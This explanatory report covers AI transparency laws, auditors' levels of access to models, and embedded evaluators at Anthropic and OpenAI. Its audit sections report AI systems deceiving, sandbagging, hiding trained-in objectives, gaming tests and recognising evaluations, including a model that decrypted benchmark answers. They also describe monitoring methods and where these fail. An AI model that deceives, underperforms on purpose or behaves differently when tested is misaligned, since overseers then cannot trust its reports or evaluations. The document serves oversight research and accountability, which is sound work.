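| EU AI Act | Summary of training content | Technical documentation on request, access to the model | Everything outside the summary | 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| SB 53 | Safety framework, report on each new model | Incident reports, summaries of internal risks | Trade secrets and security details, with a reason | $1 million per violation |
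| AB 2013 | Summary of training data | Nothing more | Details below a "high-level summary" | None of its own |
| RAISE Act (from 2027) | Similar to SB 53 | Incident reports within 72 hours | Similar to SB 53 | $1 million, then $3 million |

### What an outsider can learn about Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, soon after SB 53 took effect. Researchers can read Anthropic's safety framework for California, its AB 2013 summary, and the model's system card, a long report on its tests.

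According to the system card, the training data came from the public web, third parties, paid contractors, users who had agreed to it, and Anthropic's own models. The card also explains how the company judged the risk that Claude could automate AI research. The model had reached the ceiling of most of the automated tests, so Anthropic relied partly on a survey of 16 employees, none of whom thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. This disclosure is useful because it shows how thin the evidence for an important judgement can be, but outsiders can't interview the employees or see what they were working on.

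| Question | What an outsider can find out | What officials could obtain |
|---|---|---|
| How big is the model, and how much compute did it take? | Nothing official | Both figures, on request from the AI Office |
| What was in the training data? | The kinds of source | More detailed documentation |
| Could it help someone build a weapon? | A summary of the tests and Anthropic's conclusion | The weights, for the Commission's own tests |
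| What are the risks of using it inside Anthropic? | What Anthropic chooses to publish | Regular summaries sent to California |

SB 53 applies only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but companies don't have to publish how many they used. Anthropic behaves as though the law covers its main models. If another company published no report, though, an outsider couldn't tell whether it had broken the law or its models fell below the threshold.

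These laws also do not give the public what it would need to reproduce a safety result. If Anthropic claimed that Claude refused 99% of dangerous requests, it could comply with SB 53 by summarising the test, without releasing the requests or the scoring rule. The law forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, so outsiders have somewhat more reason than before to believe the figure, but detecting a false one would still require access to the company's records.

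### Do companies comply?

The AI laws are too new for good evidence on compliance, but one early dispute shows how SB 53 might work. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model as a high cybersecurity risk. The group said the company's own framework required safeguards against misaligned behaviour at that level, and that OpenAI had not put them in place. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards applied only to models that could also work autonomously for long periods. OpenAI had published a framework before the law existed, but SB 53 made departing from it a possible violation, which also gives companies a reason to write vaguer frameworks.

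New York City offers a longer record. Since July 2023 its Local Law 144 has required employers that use automated tools to choose among job candidates to get an independent bias audit every year and publish a summary. The auditor calculates, for each sex and ethnic group,

impact ratio = selection rate of the group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

If a tool selects 50% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.6. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a low one and keep using the tool.

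For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to give candidates. The law covers only tools that replace human judgement or substantially assist it, and each employer decides whether its own tool does. An employer with no report on its website may have used no such tool, thought the law didn't apply, or ignored the law.

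Weak enforcement made this worse. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city department responsible for enforcing the law. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, but the auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies. The department had received only two complaints in two years, which is unsurprising because candidates rarely know that software has rejected them.

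SB 53 should work better than New York City's law in some respects. It covers a handful of famous companies rather than thousands of employers, and a journalist can easily check whether OpenAI has published a framework. But its compute threshold creates the same ambiguity as the city's definition, because only the company knows whether it is covered. A public register of covered developers and models would remove that ambiguity.

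### A federal bill

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) would create a list of large developers. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it with four colleagues in July 2026. It was still before a House committee in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). This Congress ends in early January, so the sponsors will probably have to reintroduce it.

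The U.S. House of Representatives' bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), starts from the same threshold as SB 53, 10²⁶ operations. A developer counts as "large" if over 36 months it has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. For "very large" developers, the thresholds are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. Large developers would need a yearly audit of whether they follow their own frameworks. Very large ones would also have to hire a licensed verification organisation, which would report at least every six months on whether their safeguards are good enough. Under SB 53, by contrast, a company can comply by following a weak framework.

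Verifiers would get unredacted records and access to staff and systems. Developers could impose narrow security rules on verifiers, who would have to report any serious limit on their access. The Commerce Department could order an extra assessment to "reproduce or validate" earlier findings. Neither SB 53 nor AB 2013 provides for such an assessment.

The bill would also let a company black out trade secrets in what it publishes, but the department would get the full text of its model reports. If a participating state attorney general thought a company had removed too much from a verifier's report, the department would have to review the redaction within 30 days. The public couldn't use the Freedom of Information Act to obtain the verifiers' reports. Fines would go up to $1 million per violation, as in California, but each day would count as a separate violation, so a company that withheld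 a report for a year could owe $365 million.

### Voluntary terms

President Trump opposes federal legislation of this kind and has preferred voluntary agreements. On 29 September 2026 he and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord at the White House. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the companies promised strong internal controls, an independent external auditor to assess them, and a board committee to read the auditors' reports. According to the accord, it may make sense to turn these steps into law over time. Trump called it "morally binding", but *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) notes that nobody announced any means of enforcement. The auditors' findings could reach the board committee without being disclosed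 to the public.

The government's arrangement for testing models before release is also voluntary. An executive order of 2 June 2026 invites companies to give officials access to advanced models up to 30 days before public release. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) describes earlier testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The White House finished the detailed framework in early August but decided not to publish it. Only companies that may take part will know the terms, according to Forlini's *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026).

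There are good reasons to keep the test questions private, and details of a model's hacking ability could help criminals, but these reasons don't apply to the rules themselves. The EU has published the procedure by which it can demand a company's model weights, including the deadlines and the company's right to object, without revealing anything about a particular model. In the United States, even some developers don't know the rules. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that smaller AI companies are unhappy with the secrecy.

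## What auditors can find with each kind of access

The European Commission can now demand a model's weights, while most outside auditors see only its answers. How much this difference matters depends on what the auditor wants to check. An auditor who suspects that a hiring model favours men can learn most of what they need from its decisions, but one looking for a model's hidden goal might read thousands of its answers and find nothing.

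### The ladder of access

The kinds of access form a rough ladder, and each step allows things that the one before it did not.

| Access to | What an auditor can newly do |
|---|---|
| Answers | Run test questions, count refusals, look for requests that get past the safeguards |
| Word probabilities | See how close the model came to a different answer |
| Internal activity | Train a detector to look for signs of lying or of recognising a test |
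| Weights | Calculate which inputs will break the model, retrain it, rerun any answer |
| Training data | Search for test questions, private messages or malicious documents |
| Internal documents | Compare published results with unpublished ones, see how the company decided on a release |

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* argues that every audit needs at least black-box access, because the system's answers are direct evidence of how it would behave in use. A company's documents, by contrast, might describe a filter that doesn't work. Black-box access can give auditors much more than customers get. Charnock and colleagues include in it the model's full written reasoning and the option to switch off filters, which help an auditor distinguish a model that can't do something from one that refuses to.

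Access to word probabilities makes rare behaviour easier to find. Suppose a model starts a harmful answer to a certain request once in 1,000 times. An auditor who sees only text would have to send the request about 3,000 times to have a 95% chance of seeing one. An auditor who also sees the probabilities could spot the behaviour with one request, if harmful answers start in a recognisable way.

With access to internal activity, an auditor can train a probe, a small program that predicts some property from the numbers inside the network. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, by Casper and colleagues, gives the example of a chatbot that may adapt its answers to please liberal or conservative users. An auditor could compare many answers and still miss the cases where it does this. If no probe could predict from the internal activity whether a user was liberal or conservative,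 that would be stronger evidence that the chatbot treats both groups alike. But a large model's internal activity probably does differ between the two groups, and the auditor would then have to find out whether that difference affects the answers.

An auditor with access to the weights can calculate how each small change to an input would affect the output, and use this to search systematically for a damaging input. The auditor can also retrain the model on a few examples to see whether safety training removed a dangerous ability or only suppressed it. Both are possible without a copy of the weights, because the company can run the auditor's programs on its own servers. Casper and colleagues call this arrangement "de facto white-box" access. Charnock and colleagues place retraining on an auditor's own data one step lower, under grey-box access.

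An auditor with the training data can check it for harmful or illegal material. Casper and colleagues cite researchers who searched widely used public datasets and found child-abuse material that others had overlooked. Internal documents can show how many tests a company ran before choosing which results to publish. An auditor could read these documents without access to the model, so the kinds of access don't have to come in this order.

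### Three simulated audits

An auditor who can't get deep access might be able to compensate in other ways. Goyal and colleagues tested this in November 2026 by training probes to do an auditor's job. They varied how much of the model the probe had access to, the number of queries, and the size of the probe. They ran each combination 64 times and drew contour lines through the combinations that performed equally well. An auditor can trade one resource for another where a line slopes, but adding more of a resource doesn't help where the line runs parallel to that resource's axis.

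The first task was to measure discrimination. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers, programs that give a yes-or-no decision, and deliberately made some of them more biased than others. The probe had to estimate

fairness gap = difference between the two groups' shares of "yes" decisions

from a classifier's responses to 4, 10, 50 or 100 made-up people, half of them from each group. Using a bigger probe reduced the average error by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries. More queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10, as long as the probe had at least 10,000 weights. Seeing inside the classifier reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. For scale, a classifier that accepts 50% of one group and 40% of the other has a gap of 0.10.

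This makes sense because the gap is a difference between two averages of the classifier's decisions. If a classifier accepts about half of each group, an estimate made by counting decisions has a standard error of 50 percentage points with four people and 10 points with 100. For a bias audit like the ones New York City requires of hiring tools, a large set of candidates' records is therefore likely to be more useful than the vendor's model weights.

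### Detecting faked answers

In the second task, the developer cheats. For example, an auditor sends a loan model the details of an applicant it would reject. The developer secretly runs the model on a similar applicant it accepts, and returns that result instead. The probe receives the auditor's query and the developer's response, and scores how suspicious the response looks.

Goyal and colleagues judged these scores by their AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". To draw the curve, one tries every possible cut-off for the score and plots the share of faked responses caught against the share of honest ones wrongly flagged. The area under the curve equals the chance that a random faked response scores higher than a random honest one:

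AUROC = (pairs in which the faked response scores higher + half of any ties) ÷ all pairs

Suppose three faked responses score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three honest ones score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. There are nine ways to pair a faked response with an honest one, and the faked response scores higher in seven of them, so the AUROC is 7/9, or about 0.78. Guessing gives 0.50 and a perfect detector gives 1.

A probe given only the yes-or-no decision scored about 0.50, regardless of its size or the number of queries, because a single decision can't show which applicant it belongs to. On average, access to the raw score behind the decision added 0.08, and access to the hidden layer nearest the output added another 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing, but the layer nearest the input added 0.05, probably because it keeps more information about the applicant. More queries helped up to about 100 per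 classifier.

These gains bring the average to only about 0.7, so even the probes that saw every layer often missed the fraud. An auditor with the weights could do much better by rerunning the query and comparing the results, if the developer had handed over the right weights. Goyal and colleagues did not test that step.

### Detecting lies

For the third task, Goyal and colleagues used four open-weight language models with 24 billion to 72 billion weights. In their data, a user asks whether a statement is true, and separate instructions tell the model to be truthful or to deceive. A reply counts as a lie if the instructions called for deception and the model gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise answers correctly. The probe receives the question and the reply but not the instructions. The table gives the average AUROC.

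| | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| No hidden layers | about 0.73 | 0.90 |
| One hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

A probe with access to one hidden layer did better with 100 transcripts than a probe with access to none did with 3,000. Each further layer added 0.01 or less to the score. With 3,000 transcripts, making the probe 25 times bigger added at most 0.035. But results varied a good deal between models. Probes with access only to the text scored 0.91 on Google's Gemma and 0.78 on Mistral. On Mistral, probes also kept improving as they were given more layers. If a rule based the required access on tests of Gemma, auditors of Mistral would get too little.

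Even a lie detector with an AUROC of 0.98, where 1 is perfect, might catch 90% of lies while flagging 5% of honest replies. If 10 of 10,000 replies were lies, the auditor would get nine lies and about 500 false alarms.

The probes also did much worse on kinds of lies not in their training data. With full access and all the data, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67. The new lies included pretending not to know something when a user had stated a harmful purpose, and choosing a different answer under similar pressure. On the second kind, probes for Llama and Mistral scored 0.49 and 0.47, no better than guessing. Training on more transcripts often made this slightly worse. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the probes had partly learned to recognise the effect of an instruction to lie, which is absent when a model lies for another reason. An auditor can't know which kind of lie to expect,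 so a high score on familiar lies is weak evidence that a detector will work in a real audit.

The experiments have other limits. The classifiers in the first two tasks had fewer than 900 weights each and worked on artificial data. Goyal and colleagues use "compute" to mean the size of the probe, and even the biggest probes in the lie task were tiny by AI standards, so their result does not mean that auditors can manage with few chips or small budgets for test fees. The contour charts show the best of the 64 runs, while an auditor may get only one. The probes also learned from examples with known answers, which real auditors often lack.

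### Looking for hidden behaviour

In 2024, when outside auditors of the leading closed models mostly had black-box access, Casper and colleagues argued for deeper access. They pointed out that auditors can try only a tiny fraction of possible inputs, and that a company that knows the test questions can correct those answers without fixing the underlying fault. A professional auditor disagreed in *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), a post on the mathbabe blog, and dismissed the paper as academics writing about something that mostly happens outside academia. For audits of discrimination, later results from Goyal and colleagues support the auditor's view.

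A 2025 auditing game gave Casper and colleagues some support on a different kind of question. Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to work out what it was. The three teams that succeeded had both the weights and the training data, while the one that failed had only API access. The game therefore can't show whether the weights or the training data were decisive.

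Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) complicate this picture with a larger experiment, *AuditBench*. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering every user or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and trained each model not to admit to it. An AI agent then investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, making ten guesses about the hidden behaviour per investigation.

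With ordinary chat alone, the agent identified the behaviour 35.5% of the time. Its best tool raised this to 58.0%. With that tool, a second model wrote many varied pieces of text, and the model under investigation continued them outside the usual chat format. Another good tool made the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply. One model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic, and with this tool it invented users who said they worked there. The agent followed this clue and identified the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts.

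Tools that read or changed internal activity were less useful. On the easiest models, they raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On the models trained more strongly against confessing, they made the agent slightly worse. One tool meant to make the models more honest often made them admit to faults they didn't have, so the agent wasted time on false leads.

This weakens the case that white-box access is always better, but less than it first appears to. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and sometimes failed to interpret the right evidence when it had it. For example, one model cheated on programming problems by writing in the expected test results. An internal tool pointed to the format of such problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about code. A skilled human might have done better. The best "black-box" tools also require control over the exact text that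 goes into the model, which ordinary chatbot customers don't have.

Even auditors with deep access can fail to identify models that hide their abilities. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game in which auditors examined five models, some of which their opponents had trained to hide an ability by doing badly on tests. When the auditors could question the models and probe their internal activity, they classified one of the five correctly. Once they could also retrain the models, they classified two correctly, slightly below the 2.5 that coin tosses would average. Retraining restored the hidden abilities, but it sometimes improved the honest models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been hiding anything. With only five models and one team of auditors, the game can't give a reliable success rate, but it suggests that measuring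 what a model can do is easier than proving that it held back.

### Models that recognise a test

An audit is useful only if the model behaves during the test much as it does in normal use. Models have become good at telling tests from normal use. In *EvalDetectBench*, four open models judged whether transcripts came from tests or from real use, with AUROCs of 0.78 to 0.81. Three leading closed models rated transcripts from some benchmarks as more than 83% likely, on average, to be tests. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost no awareness of being tested to nearly the American level within a few months. In a more extreme case, described in Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026), the model worked out which web-search test it was taking and decrypted the answers.

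Auditors need to know whether a model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers edited the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3. When the researchers removed thoughts about being in a test, the rate of covert misbehaviour rose from 13.2% to 24.2%, and it fell from 24.5% to 18.6% in another set of trials where they inserted such thoughts. An ordinary API customer can't edit a model's reasoning in this way.

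A simpler experiment needed only the ability to prompt the models. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task on which Anthropic's models often cheated and added a line saying that it was part of a benchmark. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the earlier Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the result very tentative. It covers one task, and telling a model that it is being tested is different from the model noticing on its own.

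Auditors can look in a model's written reasoning for signs that it recognises a test, but they will miss many cases. In Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, the model mentioned a possible test 0.8% of the time, while its internal activity showed signs of recognition 6.5% of the time. For the newer Mythos 5.2, Anthropic found that recognition appeared to affect a concrete choice in 43% of the transcripts from its automated audit, up from between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. The 43% comes from a different method and can't be compared with the 6.5%. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that the company gave little or no estimate of how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction. Without that estimate, readers can't tell whether the audit made Mythos 5.2 look safer than it is.

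Apollo Research wants outside evaluators to have access to a model's full written reasoning, its internal activity and versions with fewer safeguards. If a company alters a model's internal activity to suppress its awareness of tests, Apollo wants outsiders to be able to do the same. Apollo tests models for AI companies and would benefit from better access, but the evidence supports at least part of its request, because reading the reasoning alone misses cases. It is less certain that altering internal activity would help. A similar honesty tool in *AuditBench* produced false confessions, so auditors would need to check that the alteration hadn't caused the bad behaviour they found.

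*The Evaluation Differential* (2026) proves that test scores alone can't reveal the difference between a model's behaviour in tests and in use. A model that refuses 99% of dangerous requests everywhere would get the same score as one that refuses 99% in tests and 90% from customers. The paper therefore recommends narrower claims. In this example, an auditor would say only that the model refused 99% of dangerous requests under the stated test conditions. To find out how the model handles real requests, the auditor would need the company's usage logs.

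### Failures too rare for a test to find

Even a model that can't recognise tests may fail too rarely for an auditor to notice. If an auditor sends n randomly chosen requests and sees no failure, they can be 95% confident only that the true failure rate is below about 3 ÷ n. A thousand harmless answers are consistent with a failure rate of 0.3%, which would mean 3,000 failures a day if customers made a million similar requests daily. Lowering the limit to one failure a day would take about three million test requests, and the calculation would still hold only for requests like those tested.

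Casper and colleagues hope that auditors will eventually understand a network's calculations well enough to rule out some failures without trying every input. Researchers have done this for networks performing simple tasks. Nobody can yet do it for a whole commercial language model, so white-box access helps auditors find failures but doesn't let them prove that there are none.

### Grading access and confidence

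There is no agreed standard for how much access an audit needs. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act, calls for "appropriate" access without defining it exactly. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels, each including the ones before it.

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the model | Answers, written reasoning, checkpoints, versions without refusals or filters | Word probabilities, retraining on the auditor's data | Internal activity, gradients, custom retraining methods, direct access to the filters |
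| Information | Topics in the training data, safeguards and their performance, statements about internal tests | Detailed methods of internal tests | Breakdown of the training data, full internal test reports |
| Time | At least 20 working days | At least 20 working days | More than 20 working days |
| Suitable for | Minor updates, low-risk models | Models with much greater abilities | The biggest jumps in ability, releases that depend on the results |

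They think leading companies could offer Level 2 now, because existing contracts and technical controls can deal with most of the security risk. Even the 20 days in Level 1, which come from the Code of Practice, are more than outside evaluators had with Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had only about a week, which is too short to design new tests or repeat failed ones.

Charnock and colleagues doubt that one aspect of access can replace another. An auditor with every training document might still miss a hidden trigger that would be easier to find in the model's internal activity. Goyal and colleagues suggest that companies and auditors could bargain, with more queries making up for less access, but their experiments support this only for some tasks. Extra queries helped measure discrimination, but when auditors saw only the model's decisions, no number of queries helped them detect faked answers.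 A general rule that let companies offer more queries instead of deeper access would therefore leave auditors unable to check some claims.

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which grade how much confidence readers can place in an audit's conclusion. At the lower levels, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them and mostly assess one system. Level 1 is the best of current practice, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a starting point for all leading developers. Level 2, their near-term goal for the most advanced companies, requires access to more confidential information, less reliance on the company's statements and an assessment of risks across the whole organisation. At Level 4, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company, but Brundage and colleagues say that Levels 3 and 4 aren't yet technically or organisationally feasible.

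Auditors can have excellent access to a model and still depend on the company's unverified statements. For example, a company could give them the model's weights and unlimited time, but they might have to take its word that customers use the same model.

Governments are working on common methods for evaluating AI. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include Britain, the United States and the EU, published a best-practice document in July. The network calls outside evaluators "crucial to supporting trusted adoption of advanced AI" (NAAIMES, 2026). Common methods would make audits easier to compare, but the network can't force companies to give auditors access to their models.

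## Who is let in to audit, and what they may publish

Most people who audit closed AI models from the inside are invited by the company, which also has a large say in what they see and publish. Anthropic and OpenAI both offered outsiders better terms in late 2026, but OpenAI's terms fell short of what its chief executive had promised.

### The older terms

A year earlier, outside assessors needed OpenAI's written approval to publish their work. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reproduces parts of the contracts and says the company reviewed publications for confidentiality and accuracy. One excerpt classes both the assessor's work and the contract's terms as confidential, so an assessor who thought the restrictions had distorted a report could not freely tell readers what those restrictions were.

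Anthropic had similar power over some outside reviews until recently. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* while working for METR, a nonprofit that studies whether AI developers could lose control of their models. They read only Anthropic's internal risk report, and the company could veto their review or redact any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers made small changes after its feedback but kept their conclusions. Even an unused veto can influence a review, because the reviewers know about it while they write.

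METR had tried a looser arrangement in a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI early in the year. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) begins with a statement that, except where noted, the companies' redactions left out nothing important to its conclusions.

### What the companies promised in September

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". They would check whether Anthropic kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its finished models and how it trained them. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded on 12 September with a similar pledge.

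The AI Evaluator Forum, a coalition of evaluation groups, set out its conditions in an open letter on 18 September, signed by dozens of people including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. According to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026), the signatories wanted evaluators to have the same access to systems, data, tools and workspaces as a company's internal assessors. They also wanted evaluators to be able to reach the board, publish freely and work without fear of retaliation, and each company to admit several groups with different specialities. METR belongs to the forum, so the letter was partly a negotiating position for organisations that hoped to be let in. Most of these conditions would also benefit the public, especially the freedom to publish.

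Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes a technical case for placing outside evaluators within AI companies. Outsiders had usually tested the final version of a model shortly before release, but OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face much earlier in development, so testing the final version could not have caught the breach. Some of the worst risks also depend on how a company uses and monitors its models internally, which testers can't see if they only have access to the model.

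### The agreements compared

Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving METR employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the arrangement covers six METR staff, who work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment. On 16 November, OpenAI named four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: Apollo Research, METR, the nonprofit laboratory Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that analyses models' internal activity.

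| Assessor | Subject | Access | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks from Anthropic's models and safety practices | Employee-like, ongoing | No veto, but Anthropic can redact non-public information |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to undermine their developers' control | Selected models, checkpoints, data and records, for four months | OpenAI can request redactions; extra rules for what employees say |
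| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | OpenAI can request redactions |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | A handful of models and selected tests, for six weeks | OpenAI can request redactions; no results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Models' internal activity | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, with some for the public |

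OpenAI has more control over the questions than Anthropic appears to have. It agreed a separate subject with each assessor, which divides the work by expertise but gives nobody a mandate to look at everything. METR can set and change its own priorities within its subject. Apollo has four claims to assess: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not provoke subversion, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

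Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the best public description of the terms. Transluce's staff will see the models' full written reasoning, transcripts from earlier training and test runs, and documents in which OpenAI argues that a model is safe. They can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether they get it. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. OpenAI also has to approve each Transluce employee and can screen them for security risks and conflicts of interest. Transluce says this is not comparable to the access an OpenAI employee has.

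The work starts in early December, so its six weeks include Christmas and New Year. That is still longer than the 20-working-day minimum that Charnock and colleagues recommend. Apollo has a six-person team and four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

Transluce can examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it may not publish results about that model, even if it finds that the model deceived its users. The full version of its report goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which also hears disputes over access and redaction that the company's executives can't settle. The committee is part of OpenAI's own governance, though OpenAI calls it independent, and an assessor who disagrees with it has no outside body to appeal to.

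Apollo plans two public reports, one on training incentives and the other on tests, internal use and detection. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the rules for publishing them. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but may not request a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to judge them. These rules improve on the 2025 contracts, under which even the terms were confidential.

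Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. Security researchers often accept a delay of about 90 days for the same reason. A delay makes sense for a trick that gets past a model's safeguards, because criminals could use it before the company fixes the problem. There is less reason to delay a finding that the company overstated a test result, since publishing that can't help an attacker.

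### What employees say

Apollo may publish information from conversations with OpenAI's employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a team stopped a test early because the results looked bad. Apollo could look for the test's logs and publish what they showed. If there were no logs, it would have to ask OpenAI for a formal statement. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could say so and explain how that limited its conclusions.

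The rule has a reasonable purpose, because employees can misremember or repeat rumours. But when Apollo asks OpenAI to confirm what it heard, it reveals roughly what was said, and a manager may be able to guess who said it. That could make employees more careful about what they tell an assessor.

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance with them. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She argued that employees help assessors find their blind spots. OpenAI replied that assessors could ask to speak to other employees, that no standards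 for this kind of work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

### METR's first report from inside Anthropic

METR published its first results from the Anthropic arrangement on 5 November, after studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR says that it could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated aim was to withhold confidential details that might help competitors move faster. METR was allowed to list the important evidence it could and could not discuss, though it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing the secret.

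The access did reveal something that outsiders could not have found. Anthropic's public risk report in August acknowledged that AI was speeding up its research considerably, but put the gain at less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate was just below two, and it thought this more likely too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. This was consistent with the public statement, but few readers would have guessed that the number was so close to two, and METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told them more.

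METR also disagreed with Anthropic on the more important question of whether Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic could not veto this conclusion. But readers can't judge who is right, because some of the evidence was redacted, and METR says much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

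Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving a personal view, had warned about this problem in September. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that the study of loss-of-control risk is too young for evaluators simply to certify that a company is safe. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a model would try to escape human control, so other researchers need to see the evidence and debate it. A financial auditor, by contrast, can give a short verdict because accountants largely agree on how to check accounts.

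Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) makes the fair point that some of the relevant information could help malicious actors and some, such as details of compute and training, is commercially sensitive. But commercial sensitivity fades with time. Figures on how fast Anthropic worked in October 2026 will probably be little use to a competitor in 2028, but could still help researchers check whether METR judged them well. One of OpenAI's 2025 contract excerpts ended confidentiality after two years for anything that wasn't a trade secret. Companies could apply a similar limit to redacted evidence.

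### The dispute over Apollo's access

When OpenAI's programme began, Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the terms did not meet Altman's pledge of employee-level access. OpenAI's announcement did not mention that pledge. OpenAI said the programme fulfilled its commitments under the White House accord of 29 September, which Mowshowitz finds plausible because the accord asked for much less than Altman had pledged.

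In early December the argument turned to whether OpenAI was keeping to the terms it had announced. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said that OpenAI had interpreted the full scope of the assessment as "one part of one model's training". Mark Chen, who leads research at OpenAI, called this a "mischaracterization of the initial access we were intending on giving Apollo" (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*). He added that OpenAI was disappointed by what it saw as an attempt to influence the decision during talks.

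Chen's answer doesn't rule out Apollo getting more access later. But in its description of the first stage, OpenAI promised "selected public and unreleased models and training checkpoints", in the plural, as well as training data, test results and records of flagged behaviour. Access to part of one model's training would be hard to reconcile with that promise. It would also not be enough for Apollo's four claims, because Apollo might learn whether that part of the training rewarded subversion, but not whether models had attempted subversion while OpenAI's staff were using them.

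In a memo, Nightingale similarly called the access "insufficient to assess the claims scoped for Apollo's assessment". The talks had not finished by 5 December. Apollo could complain in public only because it had secured the right to explain the limits of its work. Under the 2025 terms, outsiders might never have heard of the disagreement.

### Six days to investigate a breach

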